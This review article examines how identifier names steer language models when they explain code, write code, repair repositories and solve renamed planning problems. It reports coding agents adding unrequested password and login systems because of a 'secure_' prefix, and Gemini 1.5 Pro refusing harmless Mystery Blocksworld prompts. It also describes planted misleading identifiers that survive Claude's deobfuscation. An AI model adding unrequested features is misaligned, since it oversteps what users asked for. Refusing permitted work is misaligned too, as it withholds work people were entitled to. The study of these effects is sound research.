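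### What limits the finding

Names mattered much less when nearby code revealed the answer. In a control experiment, Shen and colleagues picked 317 variables whose type a reader can work out from nearby code (after `x = []`, for instance, `x` is a list). They renamed only that variable and asked models for its type. GPT-4o-mini scored 82.6% with original names, 79.5% with anonymous names and 84.9% with misleading ones. The scores of GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama 3.1 70B changed by less than three points. No difference from the original names was significant after correction for multiple tests. The only significant difference was contrary to expectation, as GPT-4o-mini scored 5.4 points higher with misleading names than with anonymous ones.

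The 95% interval for that contrast runs from 1.2 to 9.8 points, so an experiment of this size could easily miss an effect of two or three points, but not one of twenty. Names can still matter when the code determines the answer. It also did so in the choice between two descriptions, where misleading names lowered GPT-4o-mini's score by 23 points. The control differed in two other ways, since it changed one name instead of all the local ones and required the model to read only a line or two.

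One code completion result was a clear exception to the general pattern. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 passed 86.2% of HumanEval problems with original names, 89.4% with anonymous names and 57.5% with misleading names. HumanEval is small, so the gain from anonymous names could be noise, but the score with anonymous names still suggests that this model didn't need the original names to follow the code.

Some names also matter more than others. When the researchers replaced one identifier per snippet, the average summary score was 16.8 for function names, 18.5 for parameters and 19.0 for local variables. A likely reason is that a function's name describes its purpose, as does a one-sentence summary. Frequency can't explain the order, because a function's name appeared about once per snippet and a parameter's about three times. The order might differ for tasks that depend on intermediate values.

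The anonymous snippets also contained clues, because Face/Off doesn't change names from outside the snippet, such as calls to a library. In an additional test, the researchers moved those names away from where the code used them, and GPT-4o-mini's matching accuracy fell from 79.3% to 75.5%, compared with a control with a similar block of extra code.

Shen and colleagues tried several remedies on the summary task. They added examples with altered names to the prompt, or added a warning that names might be wrong and an instruction to replace them with neutral ones before answering. Both helped somewhat with misleading names, but neither restored scores to the level of the original code. They also fine-tuned small models on anonymised code. For CodeT5, this raised the score under misleading names from 11.7 to 15.0 but lowered the score under the original names from 22.6 to 20.9.

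The biggest limitation is the age of the models. Face/Off appeared in September 2026 but tested no model released after 2024 and none that reasons at length before answering.

### Newer models

Two studies from 2025 asked stronger models to describe renamed code. *The Code Barrier* (Nikiema, Samhi and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on 250 Java programs and found that renaming lowered the share of accurate descriptions by 18.6 percentage points on average, and by 7.3 for GPT-4o. These figures don't isolate the effect of names, because the models described the original programs directly but first rewrote the renamed ones in readable form, and GPT-4o then described the rewrites. A model therefore also lost points if it garbled a program while rewriting it.

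In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) had models summarise both versions directly. They tested GPT-4o, Qwen3-Coder 480B, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick, and used GPT-4o to judge the summaries. On Python classes from the ClassEval benchmark, renaming lowered GPT-4o's score from 87.3 to 58.7 and DeepSeek V3's from 87.7 to 76.7. One class implemented the game Minesweeper. GPT-4o recognised the game when the class had its original names, but after the renaming it described grid updates line by line without identifying their purpose.

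On solutions to competitive programming problems from LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o's score fell only from 73.4 to 70.1. Variable names in those programs conveyed little to begin with, since their median length is about two characters, compared with eight in ClassEval. The programs also use standard algorithms that a reader can recognise from the structure of the code. In a class that tracks a business process or a game, the names may be the only indication of its purpose, and without them a model should give a vaguer summary.

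Predicting what a program returns should not depend on names at all. Le, Pham and colleagues tested this on 96 LiveCodeBench programs and 37 ClassEval programs, with five runs each, and required the models to reason step by step. Besides anonymous and misleading names they tried look-alike names, long strings of characters such as `l` and `1` that are hard to tell apart. These are the accuracies on LiveCodeBench:

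| Model | Original | Anonymous | Look-alike | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 75.5% | 68.7% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 99.3% | 94.5% | 88.4% | 93.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 99.3% | 98.6% | 91.8% | 97.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.2% | 65.3% | 56.4% | 75.5% |

Two of the models did about as well with misleading names as with anonymous ones, and the other two did clearly better with misleading names. On ClassEval, where a single program is worth 2.7 points, scores for the two kinds of names were within four points of each other, and neither kind was consistently ahead. So there is no sign that the wrong meanings steered these models. Look-alike names lowered scores the most on LiveCodeBench, which suggests that much of the loss comes from difficulty keeping track of variables. A model working through a program has to keep its variables apart, and distinct words make that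 easier than `var1` and `var2` do, whatever the words mean.

Small models may be more easily misled by identifier names. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, had seven models with up to 8 billion parameters predict the output of 20 short functions. The best of them, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, scored 63.8% with original names, 64.2% with anonymous ones and 51.8% with misleading ones. Most of the drop with misleading names came from the JavaScript functions. Each score is based on 500 answers but only 20 functions, so it is uncertain how far the result generalises. *Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026) also reports worse output prediction on obfuscated Java programs, but it pools renaming with three other kinds of obfuscation.

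Names that nobody has tampered with can mislead models too. Inoue (2026), in *Impact of Identifier Names and Syntactic Similarity on LLM-Based Type-4 Clone Detection*, asked six models whether pairs of Java methods were clones, which in this dataset means that they do the same thing in different ways. Human programmers wrote all 2,194 pairs, and the original names were unaltered. Masking every local name barely changed the results of the two strongest models. GPT-4.1's F1 score, which combines the share of true clones found with the share of "clone" verdicts that are right, was 0.86 with the original names and 0.88 with masked names. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.84 both times.

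Restoring only the method names to the masked code lowered GPT-4.1's overall accuracy by 2.7 points in Inoue's experiment. On pairs that were not clones, 94 answers changed from right to wrong and 34 from wrong to right (McNemar test, p < 0.000001). On true clones, 41 answers became wrong and 42 became right. The non-clone pairs that GPT-4.1 newly misclassified had more similar method names than those it still classified correctly. The effect in this 2025 model is a small shift toward calling pairs clones, and it arises because programmers give similar names to methods that do similar but not identical things.

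### Does renaming break recall?

Most of these programs come from public benchmarks, so they and their outputs may have been in a model's training data. If familiar names help the model recall a program, renaming could lower its score without making the code harder to understand. The same worry applies to planning problems with renamed objects and actions.

Le, Pham and colleagues tested this by giving the programs new inputs whose correct outputs differed from those in the dataset, then counting how often a model answered with the old output. They left out programs with only a few possible outputs, such as true or false, because a match could easily be chance. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o gave the old output for 13 programs with original names, 5 with look-alike names and 2 with misleading names. Llama 4 Maverick's counts were 9, 5 and 3. If the models were just bad at executing code, changing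 the names should not make this particular mistake less common, so the names probably help to trigger recall. They are not the only trigger, since the models still gave some old outputs after the renaming.

The results reported by Le, Pham and colleagues suggest that recall explains little of the fall in accuracy after renaming, though they consider it one of the reasons. Misleading names suppressed GPT-4o's recall more than look-alike names did, but lowered its accuracy by less than one point, compared with 14 points for look-alike names. Llama 4 Maverick shows the same pattern. DeepSeek V3 never gave an old output on LiveCodeBench under any names, but still lost 7.5 points under look-alike ones. The counts are small, and the method detects recall only when it produces a wrong answer, so it could miss a model that recalls a program and then adapts it correctly. Even so, when a score falls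 after renaming, difficulty keeping track of the names is worth considering before memorisation.

### Wrong names that survive reconstruction

In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, Guzmán Lorenzo (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6, the newest model in these experiments, to restore readable code from obfuscated JavaScript. The obfuscation tool scrambles a program's structure and hides many of its names in an encoded table, which a model can decode. Before the obfuscation, Guzmán Lorenzo had planted wrong names. In a simulation of nodes that push each other apart, the `repulsion` setting became `attraction`, and `damping` became `amplification`.

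The wrong names appeared in the restored code in all eight baseline runs, and in all five runs with a second program, a pathfinding algorithm. In 15 of 17 runs with the first program, the model wrote a correct comment next to a wrong name, such as a description of repulsion strength beside a setting called `attraction`, so it had not simply misunderstood the code. When Guzmán Lorenzo put such names in readable code instead, the model corrected them, though each test ran only once.

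Instructions to check the names made no difference. `attraction` stayed in the code even when the prompt warned that the decoded names might be adversarial, and the wrong names remained in all 12 runs across four versions of the prompt. Asking for an implementation written from scratch did help, with `attraction` then appearing in one of five runs and `amplification` in none.

The model also kept planted names that made no sense, so plausibility alone does not explain why it kept the others. In all five runs, it kept `combustion` in place of `repulsion` and `invoice` for the pathfinding program's distance estimate. Oddly, when all the planted names came from electrical engineering, the model replaced them with correct ones every time.

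It is debatable whether keeping the names was a mistake. Someone who asks a model to restore obfuscated code may want the names that were in the source, and the model kept those. On this view, the model treated the job as something like translation and added comments to explain what the code did. That explanation fits the effect of asking for fresh code, but less well the runs in which the prompt explicitly asked for each name to match the mathematics. The study covers two programs and essentially one model, and Guzmán Lorenzo alone scored the comments, knowing which names were wrong.

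### Over-reliance or a sensible bet?

Shen and colleagues call their finding *lexical overemphasis*, meaning that models give names too much weight. A competing interpretation is that names are nearly always accurate, so a model that relies on them will do well on ordinary code and badly only in experiments designed to mislead it.

A rough calculation shows what the dispute turns on. Suppose that a share $q$ of ordinary functions have names that contradict what they do, and that a reader misreads the body of a function with probability $e$. When name and body seem to disagree, either the name is wrong and the reader has understood the body, which has probability $q(1-e)$, or the name is right and the reader has misread the body, which has probability $(1-q)e$. Trusting the body is the better bet if

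$$q(1-e) > (1-q)\,e, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad q > e.$$

GPT-4o-mini chose the wrong description for 1.0% of the anonymous functions, so $e$ is about 0.01 for that task. The model should then follow the name if fewer than 1% of functions have flatly contradictory names, which seems quite likely for published code. By this standard, picking the donor's description 24% of the time is not obviously irrational.

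The calculation favours the model, though. A good reader can tell which bodies are hard to follow and would rely on the name only for those. Face/Off also replaced all the local names at once, which produced lines like `even_count = sum(num) / len(num)`. Assigning an average to a variable called a count hints that the names can't be trusted.

The remedies are a better test. Telling a model that the names may be wrong raises $q$, so a model that relied on names only because they are usually right should then switch to the body. The models in *Face/Off* did so only in part. Either some of their reliance on names was not based on the odds, or they couldn't ignore the names when told to. Both are weaknesses, at least in models from 2024 and earlier. The evidence that stronger models rely too much on names is weaker. When the models in *When Names Disappear* executed code step by step, misleading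 names did no more harm than anonymous ones. Claude Opus 4.6 described operations correctly while keeping the wrong names for them.

Misleading names misdirect human programmers too, as Shen and colleagues point out, though the size of the effect seems to vary a lot. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen took their 20 functions from an earlier study of 50 computer science students, who predicted the output correctly 40.5% of the time with original names, 38.7% with anonymous names and 38.0% with misleading ones. Beginners' accuracy fell from 34.2% to 26.3% with misleading names, but they did just as badly with anonymous ones. The most experienced students' accuracy rose from 40.5% to 55.6% with misleading names, though with groups this small, that may well be noise. The comparison makes the models' errors look more like human ones, but a tool that makes the same mistakes as the person using it is little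 help in checking code.

A simple protection against misleading names is to have a program replace all the names before the model sees the code, which doesn't depend on the model's judgement. The anonymous condition in Face/Off shows roughly what this would achieve. In the matching task, it would lower GPT-4o-mini's score by 8.6 points on snippets with good names and raise it by 11.8 points on snippets with misleading ones, so it would help overall only if more than about 42% of the snippets had misleading names. In the choice between two descriptions, it would raise the score by 23 points on snippets with misleading names without lowering it on those with good names. The names in ordinary code are usually worth keeping, but if the code comes from somebody who may want to deceive the reader, it makes sense to run the model on the code with and without its original names and look closely wherever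 the answers differ.

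## Names that shape the code a model writes

When a model writes new code, it often can't check a name against the code itself, as it can when explaining existing code. The name may then be the most specific information it has about what a function should do. Suppose a project contains the line below, and somebody asks a coding agent (a model that reads files, edits them and runs commands in a loop) to add a way to upload documents.

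```python
def secure_create_user(username, email):
```

An agent may infer from the `secure_` prefix on an existing function what the project is for, and add access checks that nobody requested. It may also name its new function `secure_upload_document` to match the existing one. A later agent with only the files to go on then finds two functions with the prefix, so the evidence about the project's purpose seems stronger, even though the second name added no information.

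### Wording and information

An experiment on students' prompts suggests that the information in a prompt affects the resulting code much more than the terminology does. In *Substance Beats Style*, Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied prompts by 80 students who had taken one programming course. Each student saw the first line of a function and a few tests, then described in words what the function should do. In 953 of these descriptions, the researchers replaced one technical term at a time with another that students use, such as "integer" with "whole number". They tried 65 substitutions on GPT-4o mini and on the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1.

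Replacing a student's unusual term with the standard one never reliably raised the pass rate. Only four of the 65 substitutions reliably changed GPT-4o mini's pass rate. Chance would produce about that many, but these four effects are probably real because the same substitutions lowered the pass rates of all three models. Two of them called a list a "set" and a string a "set of characters", and the other two replaced "return" with "print" and "display". A set is a different data type from a list, and printing a result is different from returning it, so these edits changed the information in the prompt as well as the wording. The smallest model's pass rate dropped reliably for 21 substitutions.

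To study the effect of missing information, the researchers listed the facts each task description needs, such as that the result should have two decimal places. On the students' final attempts, GPT-4o passed 86% of the time when every fact was present and 46% when at least one was missing. The rates were 57% and 16% for the larger Llama model, and 50% and 14% for the smaller one. Unlike the experiment that swapped terms, this comparison shows only a correlation, and students who remember every fact may also write better prompts in other ways.

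Lucchetti and colleagues found that some incomplete descriptions succeeded because the function and parameter names in the function's first line supplied the missing information. With `total_bill(grocery_list, sales_tax)`, for instance, a student hardly needs to explain that the second input is a tax.

Such a name can also lead the model to write incorrect code. One student asked for the total mass of the planets in a dictionary and wrote that the function should include an entry "if the key is a planet". The dictionary parameter was named `planets`, and the model wrote `if key in planets`. That condition is true for every key in the dictionary, so the function added up every mass in it.

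### When the name replaces the description

For well-known problems, a function's name can replace most of the description. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) took 50 problems from the practice site LeetCode and altered each description in up to ten successive steps. They either deleted a tenth of the words at each step or had Claude Sonnet 4 make one of two kinds of edit, replacing ordinary words with obscure technical ones or changing single words to alter the task, such as "maximum" to "minimum". They ran each series with the original function name and with the neutral name `solved`, testing 11,853 model-prompt pairs in total.

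They scored every program with the tests for the *original* problem, so a pass is not always a success. After deletions, a pass means that the model filled the gaps correctly. After a change from "maximum" to "minimum", it usually means that the model solved the old problem and ignored the new one. These are the median pass rates:

| Edit to the description | Original function name | Neutral name |
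|---|---|---|
| Words deleted | 85% | 65% |
| Obscure terms inserted | 56% | 46% |
| Task altered by single words | 46% | 34% |

Ismailov and Asanova give the drop from removing the name as 15 to 21 points in their introduction and 10 to 21 points in their results, but the medians imply drops of 20, 10 and 12 points. The comparison covers GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all from 2025. Three reasoning models were tested only with the neutral name, so the experiment can't show how much the name affects them.

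The result for deleted words is easier to interpret. With a name like `longestPalindrome`, a model can write a working program from a description that has lost most of its text. The user then gets no sign that anything was missing, so if they wanted a variant of the standard problem, they may not notice that the program solves the wrong one. It is less clear how much text the models did without. The summary of the results refers to 90% of the prompt, but the method deletes 10% of the remaining words at each step, and ten steps leave about 35% of them ($0.9^{10}$).

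Ismailov and Asanova also conclude that the original name makes models ignore real changes to the task. When the task changed, models passed the old tests 46% of the time with the original name and 34% of the time with the neutral one, and the researchers count the extra failures with the neutral name as adaptation. But a wrong program also fails the old tests, and the models left 8 to 15% of the problems unsolved even before the edits. The step-by-step results for this series also show a gap of only 3 to 6 points between the two names. The researchers acknowledge that separating adaptation from failure would require new tests for each altered problem.

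Some of the edits may not have changed the correct answer. One problem asks for the number of segments in a string, where a segment is an unbroken run of non-space characters. After an edit replaced "characters" with "phonemes", every model still split the string at the spaces, and the researchers treat this as a failure to adapt. But a string has the same number of segments whether the segments consist of characters or phonemes.

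It is also debatable what a model should do when the description asks for a minimum but the function is called `maxProfit`, since both are instructions from the user. A careful programmer would ask which one is right, but the experiment required code in every reply. So there is good evidence that a familiar name compensates for missing text, but only weak evidence that it overrides contradictory text.

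### Naming styles for variables

Yakubov (2025) compared seven ways of naming variables in *Variable Naming Impact on AI Code Completion*, a Research Square preprint. The styles were original, descriptive, minimal and obfuscated names, plus three conventions for capitals and underscores. Eight Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters completed 500 Python samples. Completions were closest in meaning to the expected code with descriptive names (an average similarity of 0.874 out of 1) and furthest with obfuscated names (0.802). Model size made about twice as much difference, with similarity rising from 0.743 for the 1-billion-parameter Llama model to 0.898 for the 7-billion-parameter one.

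The ranking is plausible, but the size of the gap is doubtful because a single model, Magistral Small, generated the samples, renamed the variables and judged the completions. It may recognise equivalent code more easily when the names are readable, or give higher scores to code that resembles its own. Yakubov points out that the judge's scores correlate strongly with measures of matching text (r = 0.945), but those measures could favour descriptive names for a different reason, because a long name that already appears in the prompt is easy to copy and every copied token counts as a match. Running the completed programs against tests would avoid both problems. Larger models might also depend less on naming style.

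### The `secure_` experiment

Eicher and Irgolic of Antimemetic AI ran an experiment on a project that grows over time, which none of the experiments above did. AE Studio (2026) lists it among the work behind its research programme. Coding agents built a programming interface for managing documents and then extended it twice. The six conditions differed only in the prefix on the names of the first four functions. Five used `secure_`, `safe_`, `energetic_`, `lazy_` or `unsafe_`, and the sixth was a control. The instructions for the extensions were identical and did not mention the prefix, and each extension went to a new agent that knew nothing of the earlier work except the code. Each condition was run three times, with three steps per run, for a total of 54 tasks.

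The task didn't mention logging in, but in all three `secure_` runs the agents added password fields and stored the passwords with bcrypt, a standard method for scrambling them so that a thief can't read them. None of the other 15 runs did this. Agents that worked with `safe_` functions created their own system of error types, and those with `energetic_` functions wrote more background workers that run alongside the main program. The structural complexity of individual functions stayed about the same throughout.

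Suppose that the prefix had no effect and that three of the 18 runs would have added password hashing anyway. Those three could be any of

$$\binom{18}{3} = \frac{18 \times 17 \times 16}{3 \times 2 \times 1} = 816$$

equally likely combinations, only one of which consists of the three `secure_` runs. The chance of this split is therefore 1 in 816, or about 0.0012.

This figure would be convincing if the researchers had chosen password hashing as their outcome in advance. But they seem to have noticed it in the finished code, where many other features could have caught their attention. A perfect match with any of the six conditions would have stood out, and the chance of one for a single feature is 6 in 816, or 1 in 136. If 20 unrelated features each occurred in exactly three runs, the chance of at least one perfect match would be $1 - (135/136)^{20}$, about 14%. With 50 features, it would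 be 31%.

That correction is probably too strict, because password hashing fits the word "secure", and nobody would have found it notable in the `lazy_` runs. If the researchers would have accepted any of 20 security features, but only in the `secure_` runs, the chance falls to $1 - (815/816)^{20}$, or 2.4%. The prefix seems likely to have had some effect, but the evidence is much weaker than it would be if the chance were 1 in 816.

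Three runs are also too few to estimate precisely how often the effect occurs. The 95% confidence interval for three out of three is 29% to 100%, and for none out of 15 it is 0% to 22%. If the three `secure_` runs are compared only with the three control runs, even a perfect split would occur by chance 1 time in 20. Counting the 54 tasks instead of the runs doesn't solve this, because the three steps of a run build on the same code and aren't independent.

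AE Studio cites the experiment as direct support for the hypothesis that a codebase's contents steer agents independently of their standing instructions. The result points that way, but the experiment is a pilot. A larger version could specify the outcome in advance, run each condition perhaps 20 times and add other words for the same idea, such as `protected_` or `hardened_`.

### Was adding passwords a mistake?

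The name `secure_create_user` gives an agent some reason to think that security matters in the project. Programmers rarely add such a prefix for no reason, and storing passwords in readable form would be a serious flaw in a function with that name. If a new colleague had added the hashing, most teams would probably think they had read the code sensibly. The contrast with `safe_` fits this view because the agents' additions followed the words' meanings in programming, where "safe" often means that a function handles errors without crashing and "secure" means that it resists attackers.

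However, the hashing came with password fields that nobody had requested. Those fields change what the program stores about people and what other software has to send it, and somebody has to maintain them. A hint about quality justifies writing the requested features carefully more than it justifies adding new ones. So it seems fair for an agent to validate inputs more strictly because of the prefix, but it should ask before adding a login system, or at least mention the addition in its summary.

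The background workers that appeared with `energetic_` are harder to defend. The word has no established meaning in programming, and a function called `energetic_create_user` gives no reason to expect them. This looks more like semantic leakage, as when a model is told that a man likes yellow and says he drives a school bus, though again there were only three runs.

### How names spread through a codebase

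Eicher and Irgolic found that the agents also copied the prefixes. An agent that saw `secure_create_user` invented the name `secure_upload_document`. When existing functions in the prompt begin with `secure_`, a new function is more likely to have the same prefix. A style guide would also recommend reusing the prefix, since consistent names make a project easier to read.

When an extension opened a separate part of the project, the new functions usually didn't have the prefix. The exception was `energetic_`, which was copied into the new part in two of its three runs. If two of the 18 runs had done this at random, they would have shared a prefix 12% of the time, so the exception may well be luck.

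Copying makes a name less reliable as evidence. A programmer who puts `secure_` in front of a function's name may be recording a decision about that function. If an agent adds the prefix only to match other functions, a later reader can't tell the difference. The same problem applies to wrong names, such as those Claude Opus 4.6 kept in Guzmán Lorenzo's experiment. Any agent that later worked with the restored files would have found those names in clean, well-commented code.

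A pilot study by Eicher and Irgolic suggests that the vocabulary of agent-written projects settles early. They compared each version's identifiers with those in the project's final version. In Gas Town, which was written by agents, the similarity rose from 8% to 81% in a single commit (one saved set of changes). In OpenClaw, also agent-written, the vocabulary changed by less than 1% over 600,000 lines of code. In human-written projects, the similarity rose unevenly but roughly in a straight line.

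This is consistent with early names shaping later ones, but doesn't show that they do. The similarity has to reach 100% at the end of any project, and agents often add a lot of code at once, which would produce a jump whatever the names were. The projects also differ in age and number of contributors.

### Agents in real repositories

Agents that repair existing software also rely on names to search the code. A typical bug report mentions a function or an error message, and the agent looks for those words in the files. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when familiar names are replaced. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from well-known Python projects, and placed a translator between the agent and the code. The translator showed the agent new names for files, modules, functions and classes, and changed the names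 in its commands back to the originals before running them. For example, `QuerySet`, a class in the web framework Django, could become `LedgerSuite`. The bug reports used the new names too.

| Model | Solved with original names | Solved with new names | Change in number of actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 37.2% | +63% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 40.4% | +33% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | +112% |

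All three drops were significant. Rewording the bug report changed nothing for the two GPT models and lowered DeepSeek-v4-Flash's score by two points, which was not significant. This agrees with what Lucchetti and colleagues found for students' prompts. When Chen and colleagues also reordered and rewrote parts of the code, the agents took more actions, and more than 80% of the extra ones went into finding and reading code. For one Django bug, the agent took 217 actions instead of 37 to reach the same repair.

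The researchers attribute the losses to memorization. In a separate test, every model could recall details such as the affected files for more than 65% of the bugs before seeing any code. But the new names also described the code less accurately than the old ones (for example, "ledger" is a poor name for a query), and that alone could lower a model's performance. To check whether the changes made the projects harder, the researchers ran GPT-5.4-mini on 110 bugs newer than the model, both with all the changes and without them. It solved 17.27% of the bugs in each case.

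That comes to 19 bugs, which is too few to settle the matter. On the older bugs, the full set of changes reduced GPT-5.4-mini's successes by about a quarter. The same reduction here would be four or five bugs, which an experiment of this size could easily miss. The number of actions is better evidence for the role of memory. It rose by 76% on the older bugs and by only 8% on the newer ones, although the new names were presumably no more apt for the newer bugs.

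Drăgoi (2026), in the Delft master's thesis *Are AI Agents for Code Robust to Metamorphic Transformations?*, found no significant loss in performance from renaming identifiers. The thesis tested Claude Code (with Claude Sonnet 4.6) and Codex (with GPT-5.1-codex) on 25 tasks from two Java projects, with ten runs per version. GPT-5 mini suggested near-synonyms for about 900 identifiers per task. After renaming, the average score rose by 2.6 points for Claude Code and fell by 0.3 for Codex. Neither change was significant, and both were smaller than the typical variation between identical runs, which was 3.6 points for Claude Code and 10.6 for Codex.

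Near-synonyms keep most of the information in a name, so one would expect a smaller effect. The scoring may also have hidden some failures. Drăgoi recorded the share of tests that passed, and most tasks had between 100 and 400 tests, many of which checked features that already worked. An agent could therefore miss the repair and lose only a few points. Chen and colleagues instead counted each bug as solved or unsolved. Together, the two studies suggest that replacing one good name with another does little harm to an agent, while removing names it knows from training makes it search much more and succeed somewhat less often. Neither study tested the strongest models of late 2026.

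Names can also misdirect an agent's search when the real code keeps its usual names. In *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) rewrote projects in 14 ways that left their behaviour unchanged, then ran four models, including Claude Opus 4.5, on 54 tasks. Success fell by up to 6.7 points, with significant drops in 6 of 16 combinations of model, agent software and benchmark. Renaming local variables was one of the 14 kinds of rewriting, but each altered project combined three kinds, so the results don't isolate its effect.

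Two of the rewrites included decoys, such as an unused method with a name taken from the bug report. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 searched for a keyword from the report and found it in several unused pieces of text, which made the relevant code harder to locate. Old projects tend to accumulate unused code with plausible names, so the same problem could occur without planted decoys.

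## Names in planning problems and mathematics

A planning problem isolates the effect of names better than a code repository does, because the prompt can state every rule the solution depends on. The best-known family of planning problems is Blocksworld, in which a hand moves blocks around a table one at a time. Suppose block a is on block b, block c is next to them, and the goal is to have b on c. The hand can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it, so it must first move a off b.

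*Mystery Blocksworld* uses the same problems with different words for the actions:

| Step | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | unstack a from b | feast a from b |
| 2 | put down a | succumb a |
| 3 | pick up b | attack b |
| 4 | stack b on c | overcome b from c |

The facts have new names too. "On" becomes "craves", "on the table" becomes "planet", "clear" (with nothing on top) becomes "province", "holding" becomes "pain" and "hand empty" becomes "harmony". The prompt gives "a craves b" as a starting fact and "b craves c" as the goal. It also includes the rules. For example, attacking an object requires province and planet to be true for that object, and harmony to be true. Afterwards these three are false and pain is true for the object.

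The solution stays the same. Let a state $s$ be the set of facts that are true at one moment. An action $x$ has preconditions $\text{pre}(x)$, facts it makes true, $\text{add}(x)$, and facts it makes false, $\text{del}(x)$. If all its preconditions are in $s$, it leads to the state

$$\gamma(s,x) = \big(s \setminus \text{del}(x)\big) \cup \text{add}(x).$$

This formula depends only on which facts are identical to which. A renaming $\rho$ that never gives two things the same name preserves that, so

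$$\gamma(\rho(s),\rho(x)) = \rho(\gamma(s,x)).$$

Renaming and then acting gives the same result as acting and then renaming. Since this holds at every step, a plan reaches the goal in the original problem exactly when the renamed plan reaches it in the renamed problem.

Classical planners are programs that search through sequences of actions, using only the structure of the problem. Drew McDermott introduced disguised problems at the 1998 International Planning Competition to check that the competing planners didn't depend on knowledge of a particular domain. The classical planner Fast Downward solves all 600 problems in the test set described below under every set of names, in about a tenth of a second each.

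### From GPT-4 to o1

Early language models failed almost completely when the names changed. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on 600 problems with three to five blocks, described in English and without a worked example. GPT-4 solved 210 with the ordinary names, 1 with the Mystery names, and none when the names were random strings such as `1jpkithdyjmlikck`. The problems belong to PlanBench, a collection of planning tests the same group started in 2022.

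In one published example, GPT-4 found a valid plan for a block-stacking problem stated in ordinary words but not for the Mystery version of the same problem. A red block stood on a blue one and a yellow block on an orange one, and the goal was to put the orange block on the red one. In the Mystery version, GPT-4's plan began by attacking object d, which amounts to picking up the yellow block as if it lay on the table. Its answer listed "planet object d" as a true fact to support this step, though the prompt had not included it.

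In that example, the prompt included a demonstration that wrote out the full state after every action. Valmeekam and colleagues report that such prompts made no significant difference, but GPT-4 solved 54 Mystery problems with this kind of demonstration and 26 with a plain one. On the ordinary problems, it solved 214 and 206, respectively. Keeping a written record therefore seems to have helped mainly when the names were unfamiliar, which makes it less surprising that models trained to reason at length later did much better.

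Not knowing what the new words stood for does not fully explain GPT-4's failures on the Mystery problems. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reports that GPT-4 solved only 10% of them even when the prompt included a translation of the new words back into ordinary names. A model that could translate the problem, solve it and translate the plan back should have come close to GPT-4's usual 35%.

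Other models of the time had the same weakness. The numbers below show how many of 600 problems each model solved without a worked example. Most come from *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024). The last two models listed are reasoning models.

| Model | Ordinary names | Mystery names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 210 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 329 | 0 | – |
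| Llama 3.1 405B | 376 | 5 | – |
| o1-mini | 340 | 115 | 21 |
| o1-preview | 587 | 317 | 224 |

The model o1-preview solved 97.8% of problems with ordinary names, 52.8% with Mystery names and 37.3% with random strings. It took 40 seconds per problem with ordinary names, 83 with Mystery names and 111 with random strings. In Logistics, a domain about delivering packages by truck and plane, it solved 94% of 200 problems with ordinary names and 52% with random ones.

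The change from 317 to 224 is hard to interpret, because the prompts with random strings also replaced the English description with PDDL, the formal language that planners read. Format alone can matter a lot. GPT-4 solved 210 of the ordinary problems when they were described in English, but only 106 when they were given in PDDL.

There is also little sign that the meanings of the Mystery names influenced the plans. In the 2023 tests with one demonstration, where both versions were in English, GPT-4 solved 26 problems with Mystery names and 12 with random strings, so names with the wrong meaning did no more harm than names with none. But this is a weak test of whether a name leads the model to a particular wrong step, because "attack" doesn't suggest any one of the available steps. Swapping the names of picking up and putting down would be a better test.

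The meanings did affect one model, though. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to answer the Mystery prompts on the grounds that doing so would be harmful, presumably because of words such as "attack" and "pain".

In 2023, Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that GPT-4's successes probably came from pattern matching, since reasoning should still work when names change. The drop from 210 to 1 is strong evidence that GPT-4 depended on familiar wording. The argument is weaker as a general test of reasoning, because a reasoner can follow the rules and still make mistakes when symbols are hard to keep apart, as with look-alike names in code. People might make such mistakes too, but the 2023 study didn't test them on the renamed version. It found that 39 of 50 participants solved an ordinary Blocksworld problem. o1-preview's results fit neither pure pattern matching nor reasoning unaffected by names, since it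 lost almost half of its successes under the Mystery names but still solved 317 problems that earlier models couldn't.

### Harder problems and newer models

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested newer models on much harder problems, and a 2026 revision added Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tests used 45 newly generated tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 planning competition, such as running an elevator, making sandwiches for children with allergies and pushing boxes through a maze. The largest Blocksworld task has 477 blocks, and some plans exceed 1,000 steps. Each model got one attempt per task, without tools, and a validator checked the plan. A second version of each task replaced the names of all actions, facts and objects with random strings.

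| Solver | Original names | Random strings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −12% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 | 0% |

GPT-3.5 solved none of the 360 tasks in either version. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more tasks than the best planner when the tasks used the original names, and nearly as many when random strings replaced them.

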